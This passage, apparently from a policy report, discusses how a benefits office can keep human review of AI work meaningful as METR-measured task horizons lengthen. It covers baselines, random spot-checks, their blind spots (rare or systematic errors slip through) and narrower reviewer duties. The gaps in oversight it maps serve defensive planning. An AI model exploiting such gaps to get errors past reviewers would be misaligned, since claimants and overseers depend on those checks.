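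Tests can also become unreliable when AI systems are able to complete very long tasks. METR times how long tasks take skilled people, then fits a curve showing how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the system succeeds half the time is called its 50 per cent time horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729. When it added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

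A 12-minute review of work that would take a person 16 hours leaves one minute for every 80 minutes of work. Reconstructing 50 such tasks would take 800 hours, four times what the office spends on review each month. Producing reference answers would take at least another 800 hours. Even METR struggles to get human comparisons. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. People may also fail long tasks because they have little incentive to finish them. METR plays down its data on how reliably people complete long tasks for this reason, according to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*.

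A system with a 16-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, which is a good reason to have a reviewer. METR's tasks mostly involve software, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score, and AI does worse on messier work. The people METR timed also knew less about each task than someone doing it as part of their job. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He is a commentator interpreting the companies' own figures, but his point fits METR's warning about messy tasks.

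The newest results also suggest that people still have better judgment than AI models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what question a benefits claim raises may be more like these tasks than like writing code.

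### What a failed reconstruction means

If a reviewer finds only 35 per cent of the secondary details in a set of long, complicated files, she may have lost the skill or stopped reading carefully, or the task may always have been too hard for anyone working under those conditions. More training might help in the first two cases, but it would be pointless if the task was too hard for anyone.

An earlier baseline can separate these explanations. If the same reviewer found 70 per cent before the system arrived, something has changed. If she found only 35 per cent, the system didn't cause the problem. The office has to measure this before it starts using the system, and it can't do so for staff who join later or for kinds of work that nobody did by hand. In those cases, it can still give a few experts as much time as they want on the same files. If they also find only 40 per cent, a reviewer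 with 12 minutes can't realistically be expected to find more.

Another option is to test parts of the task. Suppose the system recalculates ten years of payments, a job that would take a person 16 hours. Each month would take a reviewer eight minutes to recalculate, so she could do ten random months out of 120 in 80 minutes. If 12 months were wrong, she would have a 67 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, but if only one month was wrong, the chance would be about 8 per cent.

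This works only when the parts are independent. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them side by side. Its long tasks are more like repairing a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem. Similarly, if the system applied the wrong rule to all ten years of a benefits decision, a reviewer who used the same rule would find every month correct.

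Reviewers could instead have a narrower duty that they can perform. On a long recalculation, a reviewer might check that the system chose the right rule, that it used the claimant's own evidence, and that nobody recovers money before the claimant has had a chance to reply. People who test the system as a whole would be responsible for the arithmetic. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division between people who watch individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce the rules. After its marking trial, Jisc similarly advised that academics should judge the overall quality of the work and take notes before seeing any AI feedback, and that the AI should check the detailed marking criteria.

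A narrower duty is easier to test, because the tester can plant errors within it and expect reviewers to catch them. But it can also lead each group to assume that another is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk with just two overseers. The office therefore has to write down what the reviewer doesn't check and name the person who does.

Sometimes nobody can do that part of the job. Gaube and colleagues think that watching systems of several interacting AI agents in real time may be impossible, and that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. The benefits office, for example, could let the system recalculate ten years of payments but not let it recover money based on a result that nobody can check.
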